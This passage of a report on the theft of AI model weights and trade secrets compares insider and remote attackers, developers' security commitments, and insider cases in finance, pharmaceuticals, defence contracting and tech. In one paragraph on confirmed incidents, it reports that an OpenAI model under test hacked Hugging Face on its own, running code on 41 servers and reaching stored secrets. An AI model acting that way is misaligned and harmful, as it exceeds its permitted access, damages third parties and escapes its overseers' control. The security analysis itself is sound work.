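The main argument for remote attack is scale. A state can try many ways into many companies without sending anyone abroad or revealing itself to an employee who might call the police. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4-level operations a year. They also cite 2023 testimony in which Christopher Wray, then FBI director, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

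Remote attackers can often reuse their tools. Finding a flaw in widely used software may be expensive, but using it against one more company costs little. A placed agent can usually spy on only one employer at a time, and an intelligence service has only one chance to make a first bribe offer to a given engineer.

A company can reduce the number of staff who can copy its weights, but it can't take its model offline if customers pay to use it. In 2024, RAND researchers concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. They thought the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and introduce.

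AI has probably strengthened this case since then, because models have become much better at finding software flaws. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days by itself. A lone hacker with a comparable model would have a better chance than the 2 out of 5 that RAND's experts gave such attackers in 2024. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the net effect on a well-run developer is harder to judge. Models can also write convincing messages to staff, and RAND's researchers had already identified social engineering as a method that could change very quickly.

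A remote attacker who reaches the weights still has to copy them without setting off an alarm. The high scores for zero-days are weak evidence that attackers can do this, because a flaw counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights.

### Attacks that use both

Insider and outsider routes may overlap, since a capable attacker would use whatever combination works. Nevo and colleagues treat bribery and placed agents as possible parts of a longer operation, in which an employee provides access and hackers carry out the remaining steps.

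The best-known example, Stuxnet, comes from outside the AI industry. This malware damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in the late 2000s, even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. According to a Yahoo News investigation that RAND cites, the operation's planners set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant, and he allegedly brought the malware in on a USB device. The attack also targeted five of the plant's suppliers. The operation needed both outsiders who could write the malware and someone who could enter the plant.

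An insider and an outside attacker can be much more likely to steal model weights together than either would be alone. Suppose that a thief must first reach the systems that hold the weights and then get the files out unnoticed. A remote attacker has a 20% chance of completing the first step and a 50% chance of completing the second, or 10% overall. An engineer with access is certain to complete the first step but, with little hacking skill, has only a 10% chance of completing the second, which is also 10% overall. If the engineer provides the access and the attacker extracts the files, their chance is 50%. These figures are invented, but working together improves the odds whenever each is good at the step the other would probably fail.

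Cooperation also carries risks. The outsider has to reveal an interest in the weights to someone who may report it, and each partner can expose the other. An attacker who already has a good chance of succeeding alone would gain little from taking these risks.

Attacks that involve both insiders and outsiders are also hard to classify in statistics. If an administrator sells a password and a foreign agency uses it to copy the weights, one investigator might record the theft as an insider case and another might record it as a state hack.

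Based on RAND's scores, a criminal gang seems more likely to succeed through deception than bribery. A leading state could use either, and an insider who gives it access or information could be more valuable than one who attempts the whole theft. This is a judgement based on the structure of the problem, since there are no confirmed cases to test it against.

### The record of confirmed thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's earlier count of leaked models, because the LLaMA and Mistral weights leaked after the developers had given copies to outsiders. No confirmed theft appears to have become public in the following year either.

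The same review also mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and keys. These are not weights, but they can help an attacker reach them. The incident involved no human insider, and it shows that software can now carry out a serious intrusion without a person directing each step.

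An empty public record is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a theft appears in it only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it. Suppose that companies detect one theft in ten and disclose one in five of those they detect. Each theft would have a 2% chance of becoming public, and after ten thefts there would be an 82% chance that the public knew of none (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

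The lack of known thefts of a leading model's weights is some reassurance about criminal gangs, but very little about intelligence services. A gang that had stolen the weights would probably threaten to publish them, and an extortion attempt of that size would be hard to keep quiet. A government would want to use its copy in secret.

It also can't settle whether insiders or outsiders are the greater danger. Investigators have confirmed no thefts by either.

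### What developers promise

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insider threats, while others have made no public security commitments. The first group's commitment covers the same attackers as RAND's OC3 class.

A promise to stop insiders may not cover the most dangerous ones. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic wrote that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3", the set of safeguards it applied to its most capable models. Anthropic explained that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with a state's intelligence service.

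The exclusion matters because it can apply to one insider and not to another with the same job. These safeguards should stop an engineer who decides alone to copy some files, but they may not be enough if a foreign agency recruits the same engineer and supplies tools and advice. Anthropic deserves some credit for stating this limit openly, since a vaguer promise would have sounded better.

OpenAI has written in its safety framework that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Readers can't tell from this statement how capable an insider OpenAI believes it could stop.

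The law has not made these claims much easier to compare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. Laws in California and New York require large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but set no minimum standard for those plans.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to the weights. They also recommend keeping these figures confidential, because details of a company's defences could help a malicious insider.

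Developers can reasonably keep confidential how many people have access to their weights, but an outsider who doesn't know whether that number is 20 or 500 can't judge how much of a developer's risk comes from insiders. In 2024, some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

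## Finance, pharmaceuticals, defence contracting and ordinary technology firms compared with frontier AI

Other industries have dealt with dishonest insiders for much longer than AI developers have, and courts have examined many of their cases in detail. Banks lose money to insiders, drug companies lose research, defence contractors lose military designs, and technology firms lose code and plans. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable models, have something in common with each.

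### Finance

Some of the most detailed evidence on finance comes from Carnegie Mellon's CERT researchers. Their *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) analyses 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, mostly against American banks, credit unions, insurers and accounting firms. The cases came from the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. Courts found all but one of the insiders guilty.

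Most of the offenders had ordinary jobs and misused the access those jobs required. Only 6 of the 80 cases involved someone in a technical position. One accountant put an invented employee on a client's payroll and stole more than $100,000 over six years. She said she spent the money on daily expenses and credit card debt. The client was a staffing agency owned by her supervisor, who noticed the missing money only when preparing to buy a house.

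On average, these insiders committed their first known theft more than five years after being hired, and their employers took almost 32 more months to notice. Frauds that lasted less than 32 months cost the victim about $382,750 on average, and longer ones about $479,000. Managers caused larger losses than other staff ($200,105 against $112,188), but accountants cost their employers $472,096 on average. Audits uncovered 41% of the frauds, and software is known to have detected only 6%.

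The insiders mostly stole for themselves. Only 16% of the cases involved collusion, usually with outsiders, and nothing suggests that a foreign government was behind any of them. In the terms used here, most were malicious and self-initiated. The study covers only deliberate fraud, so it doesn't measure how common carelessness is in banks. Cummings and colleagues warn that the way they chose cases makes it hard to generalise to other insider fraud.

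American law bars people with convictions for dishonesty from working at insured banks unless a regulator agrees. A check for such convictions at hiring would probably have found little wrong with someone who worked honestly for five years before offending.

An AI developer can't rely on the methods that catch bank fraud. Audits work in finance because stolen money is missing from an account, whereas an engineer who copies a training recipe leaves the original in place. A fraudster also needs many small thefts to make a large sum and risks getting caught each time, but an insider needs to copy a model's weights only once. The five-year delay may not apply to AI developers either. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files about three years after he joined, and most of Anthropic's staff in November 2026 had worked there for less than two years.

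One case in the study resembles those at AI developers. Two programmers who disliked their jobs stole intellectual property because they wanted to work for a competitor.

### Pharmaceuticals

Drug companies, like AI developers, spend heavily on research whose results can fit in a set of documents. Yu Xue was a scientist at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in Pennsylvania, where she worked on cancer drugs. According to WRAL TechWire's *Former GSK scientist pleads guilty in trade secrets case linked to China* (2022), prosecutors said such products typically cost more than $1 billion to develop.

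The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Swiss Scientist Convicted by Federal Jury of Conspiracy to Steal Trade Secrets* describes a conspiracy that ran from 2010 to 2016. Xue, a GSK scientist, sent hundreds of the company's documents to Renopharma, a company she and her associates had set up in China. She also exchanged confidential research with her brother, who worked at a Swiss institute affiliated with the drug company Novartis and had founded his own company. Another GSK scientist, Lucy Xi, who was married to a Renopharma director, also sent Renopharma trade secrets. Xue and her brother had both been required by their employers to sign confidentiality agreements.

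Renopharma tried to sell GSK's unfinished drugs as its own and projected internally that it could be worth $10 billion. The FBI arrested Xue and her associates in January 2016, before they could make that money.

The Chinese government gave Renopharma funding, but Xue pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets, not to economic espionage. The immediate beneficiaries were the scientists, their relatives and their companies. As in Ding's case, a government's interest in a company is weak evidence that someone stole secrets on the government's behalf.

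Prosecutors said the conspirators had intended to cause a loss of more than $550 million, while the defence put the loss from the theft at nothing, according to vLex's *United States v. Xue*. The trial judge declined to lengthen the sentence based on the prosecutors' figure, and an appeals court agreed in 2022. According to Justia's *USA v. Yu Xue* (2022), prosecutors had failed to prove that Xue meant to hurt GSK financially, and nobody disputed that the company had suffered no actual loss.

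Xue served eight months in prison and Tao Li, another Renopharma director, served 59 days. Prosecutors had asked for ten years for Xue and seven for Li, according to Fierce Pharma's *In GSK trade secrets case, appeals court backs short sentences*.

A court would have similar trouble valuing a stolen AI model. The developer would still have its own copy, and it might lose no customers if the thief used the stolen copy in secret. The $5 billion loss in the earlier examples is therefore harder to defend than a figure for stolen money, even if the theft greatly harmed other people.

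Stolen drug research usually takes much longer to exploit than stolen model weights. A company that steals a promising compound still has to test it on patients and get a regulator's approval, which usually takes years. Drugmakers such as GSK also rely less on secrecy than AI developers do, because they patent their products and can often stop a competitor from selling a copy even after the research is stolen.

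### Defence contracting

Dongfan "Greg" Chung worked for the aerospace company Rockwell from 1973 and then for Boeing, which bought Rockwell's defence and space business in 1996. He was an engineer on the Space Shuttle and held a "secret" security clearance. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010) says that by 1979 people in China's aviation industry were writing to him to request specific information. He replied that he had sent engineering manuals, including 24 on the B-1 bomber. Between 1985 and 2003 he gave lectures in China and met government officials there.

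Investigators found Chung while looking into Chi Mak, another engineer who supplied military information to China. In September 2006 they searched Chung's house and found more than 250,000 pages from Boeing, Rockwell and other contractors, many of them in the crawl space under the floor. A judge convicted Chung of economic espionage in 2009 and later sentenced him to 188 months in prison.

At the sentencing, the judge said he didn't know exactly what Chung had passed to China, according to Newsday's *Chinese spy gets more than 15 years in prison*. Chung denied spying and said he had collected the documents for a book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer gets 15 years in spying for China*.

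Chung had been at Rockwell for about six years when the earliest known letters arrived, so he was probably not a placed agent. He may have been recruited or volunteered. In one letter he said he wanted to contribute to China's modernisation, which suggests divided loyalty more than greed. Chung's prosecutors, unlike Ding's, could show years of correspondence in which foreign officials asked for particular information.

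The US government investigates people before giving them a clearance, but Chung's clearance didn't prevent about 27 years of contact with officials who wanted his employers' secrets. Since 2016, the National Industrial Security Program has also required every contractor that handles classified information to run an insider-threat programme. The firm must put a cleared senior official in charge, train cleared staff every year, monitor activity on its classified networks and report worrying information about cleared employees to the government.

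The requirement came ten years after the search of Chung's house, so his case can't show whether it works. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared the security rules for cleared contractors with those in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found too little public data to tell which approach produced the best security.

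Some thefts from defence companies involve no foreign handler. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, copied more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area. The U.S. Attorney's Office there said he stole technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking hypersonic missiles. Prosecutors said he copied about half of the files after accepting a job at a competitor, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison in 2025. xAI makes a similar allegation against Xuechen Li.

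Military secrets often stay useful for decades. Chung's binders held many years of Space Shuttle test results, and an aerospace engineer could have learned from even the oldest. Methods for training AI models go out of date much sooner. Both kinds of secret are useful only to a buyer with the industry to exploit them.

### Ordinary technology firms

Anthony Levandowski, a wealthy engineer who left Google's self-driving car project in January 2016, is the best-known example of a departing employee who took files from a technology company. A month before he resigned, he downloaded about 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes), including circuit designs for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. He then founded Otto, which was developing self-driving lorries, and Uber agreed to buy it that August for a reported $680 million.

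Google's sister company Waymo became suspicious after a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee into an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own. Waymo sued in February 2017. A year later Uber settled by giving Waymo about $245 million in Uber shares, but said it did not believe that it had received any of Waymo's trade secrets.

Levandowski's criminal conviction was much narrower than Waymo's accusations. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts in 2019, and he pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a document that tracked the project's progress. The plea bargain doesn't show that the other charges were false, and the judge, William Alsup, called the offence the "biggest trade secret crime" he had ever seen.

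Levandowski was a malicious insider who acted mainly for himself. Uber was already working on self-driving cars and had the engineers to use stolen designs within months. No foreign government was involved, and there is no sign that Google had vetted him more closely than it would for an ordinary engineering job. In all these respects his case is closer to those at AI developers than Chung's is. Like Ding, he was caught through luck, months after he had taken the files.

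### How frontier AI compares

The table compares frontier AI with the other four industries. Entries marked "inferred" are judgements made where no good published figures exist. The rest draw on the cases and studies described here and earlier.

| | Finance | Pharmaceuticals | Defence contracting | Ordinary technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portability of the asset | Money moves by transfer | Research fits in documents | Chung took paper home, Gong copied files | Levandowski's files came to 9.7 gigabytes | Insights fit in a conversation, weights take up terabytes |
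| People with access | Many clerks and managers (inferred) | Project teams (inferred) | Cleared staff who need the information | Many engineers (inferred) | Few for weights (inferred), many for code |
| Job mobility | Moderate (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Low (inferred) | High (inferred) | Very high (inferred) |
| Hiring from abroad | Some | Common (inferred) | Clearances require US citizenship | Common (inferred) | Heavy reliance on foreign-born researchers |
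| Openness | Low (inferred) | Patents and published trials | Low, by law | Mixed (inferred) | A tradition of publishing, now weaker |
| State interest | None evident in the fraud cases | Chinese funding for Renopharma | Direct requests to Chung | None evident in Levandowski's case | High, according to experts |
| Vetting | Criminal record checks | Ordinary commercial checks (inferred) | Government investigation and monitoring | Ordinary commercial checks | Mostly commercial checks, with more at some firms |
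| Time before a thief can use it | None | Usually years | Months or years (inferred) | Months (inferred) | Weights at once, insights within weeks or months (inferred) |

The difference in vetting is the best documented, because American rules spell out what cleared contractors must do and no such rules apply to most AI staff. The difference in portability is also well supported, since anyone can measure a file's size. The evidence on job mobility is much thinner, because although researchers plainly move often between AI developers, reports focus on famous people and there is no good count of how often others change jobs.

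The number of people with access is mostly unknown. AI developers don't publish it, and the figures for banks and drug companies are no better.

Xue, Chung and Levandowski appear here because prosecutors and journalists documented their cases well, so they are unlikely to be typical. Most thefts from defence contractors may look more like Gong's than Chung's. The finance study covers many more insiders, but it leaves out those whose employers didn't call the authorities.

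### The case that AI developers resemble defence contractors

Some researchers think AI developers now face the same kind of threats as defence contractors while keeping the habits of start-ups. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue the point about threats in *AI Security Priorities*. They consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI. They also point out that ordinary commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. An investigation for a security clearance also looks at debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use.

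Two of the experts' examples are weaker than they first appear. Most of the North Korean workers who got American jobs under false names seem to have wanted wages rather than secrets. The experts also describe Ding as a thief convicted of acting for China's benefit, but a judge overturned that part of the verdict in August 2026. They may still be right, since some of them work in government and could know of cases that the public doesn't, but outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

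Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could bring the company more business. That is a reason to read the recommendations carefully, though it doesn't make the threat less real.

The evidence for start-up habits is more specific. Researchers from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US government agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that staff at leading AI developers worked on their laptops in coffee shops. They also described a security official who saw no sign of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. This reasoning was poor, because a spy has good reason to hide what he stole. But Gladstone offered no public evidence for its claim that China was stealing American AI work "on a routine basis". Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously.

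After OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room, AsiaOne ran a Reuters story, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), that cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The size of the codebase used to offer some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Some staff who complained to OpenAI's leaders concluded that the leaders cared more about competition than security.

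Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and foreign states. It said it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly restricted stores, and that the shared code doesn't include model weights. In August, before anyone had found the recorder, the company reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Both accounts could be true, since a company can restrict access to its weights and still let thousands of people read useful training code.

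The recording case adds less to this argument than some of the reaction suggests. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, reported that researchers wanted tighter limits on what employees can access. Such limits are a reasonable response to the complaints about code, but they don't stop someone from hiding a microphone. Abdulrahman Alfozan is still awaiting trial, so the spying is not yet confirmed, although Bhutia (2026), in *Espionage Comes For AI*, suggests that this may be the first confirmed case inside an AI company.

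There is also an economic argument for treating AI developers like defence contractors. Mitch and colleagues note that companies tend to spend too little on security when other people would bear much of the harm from a failure, such as a release of poison from a chemical plant. Suppose, using invented figures, that stricter vetting would halve a developer's yearly risk of losing its weights from 1% to 0.5%, and that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The vetting would save the developer an average of $25 million a year and society as a whole $125 million. If it also slowed research enough to cost the developer $100 million a year, the company would reject it even though the total benefit exceeded the cost. If the harm to outsiders were smaller, the vetting could cost more than it saved. Mitch and colleagues point out that, unlike in the nuclear industry,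 there is little precedent for judging how much harm a security failure at an AI developer could do to the public.

### The case that they don't

The known losses at AI developers look mostly like ordinary trade secret disputes. Ding took documents that he could use in his own start-up, and xAI and Scale AI accuse former employees of taking files to competitors. These cases resemble Levandowski's much more than Chung's. So far, the only verdict that an employee of an AI developer stole its secrets for a foreign government is the jury's verdict against Ding, which the judge set aside.

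Defence-style secrecy would also harm an industry that depends on speed. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict controls on staff can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. Their experts ranked background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not include them in the top ten priorities.

Security clearances would be a particular problem because they require US citizenship, and AI research relies heavily on people born elsewhere. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could check staff for ties to foreign intelligence without granting a clearance, though the government would need new legal powers to do so. The agency that investigates applicants already had a large backlog in 2025. If a check took six months, a new researcher could be shut out for that time from work that might be obsolete soon afterwards.

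Clearances also target only some types of insider. Mitch and colleagues caution that vetting for terrorism and espionage might miss people who are careless or who simply want money. Such vetting would probably have cleared most of the bank employees in the fraud study, and Levandowski too. It could also miss an engineer who leaves a storage link open to the internet, since that person may have no debts or foreign contacts.

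This reply's weakness is that it relies on cases that came to light. Investigators might never have searched Chung's house if they had not been following Chi Mak, and Boeing's known losses would then have looked more like ordinary disputes too. Chung had been in contact with China for 27 years by the time of the search, while ChatGPT has existed for only four.

The comparison with defence contractors best fits the AI developer's staff who can copy the weights of a model that a government badly wants, because a state could use the weights at once and would pay far more than a competitor could. It fits less well for an engineer whose knowledge will be out of date by next year and whose most likely outside offer is a job at another AI company.
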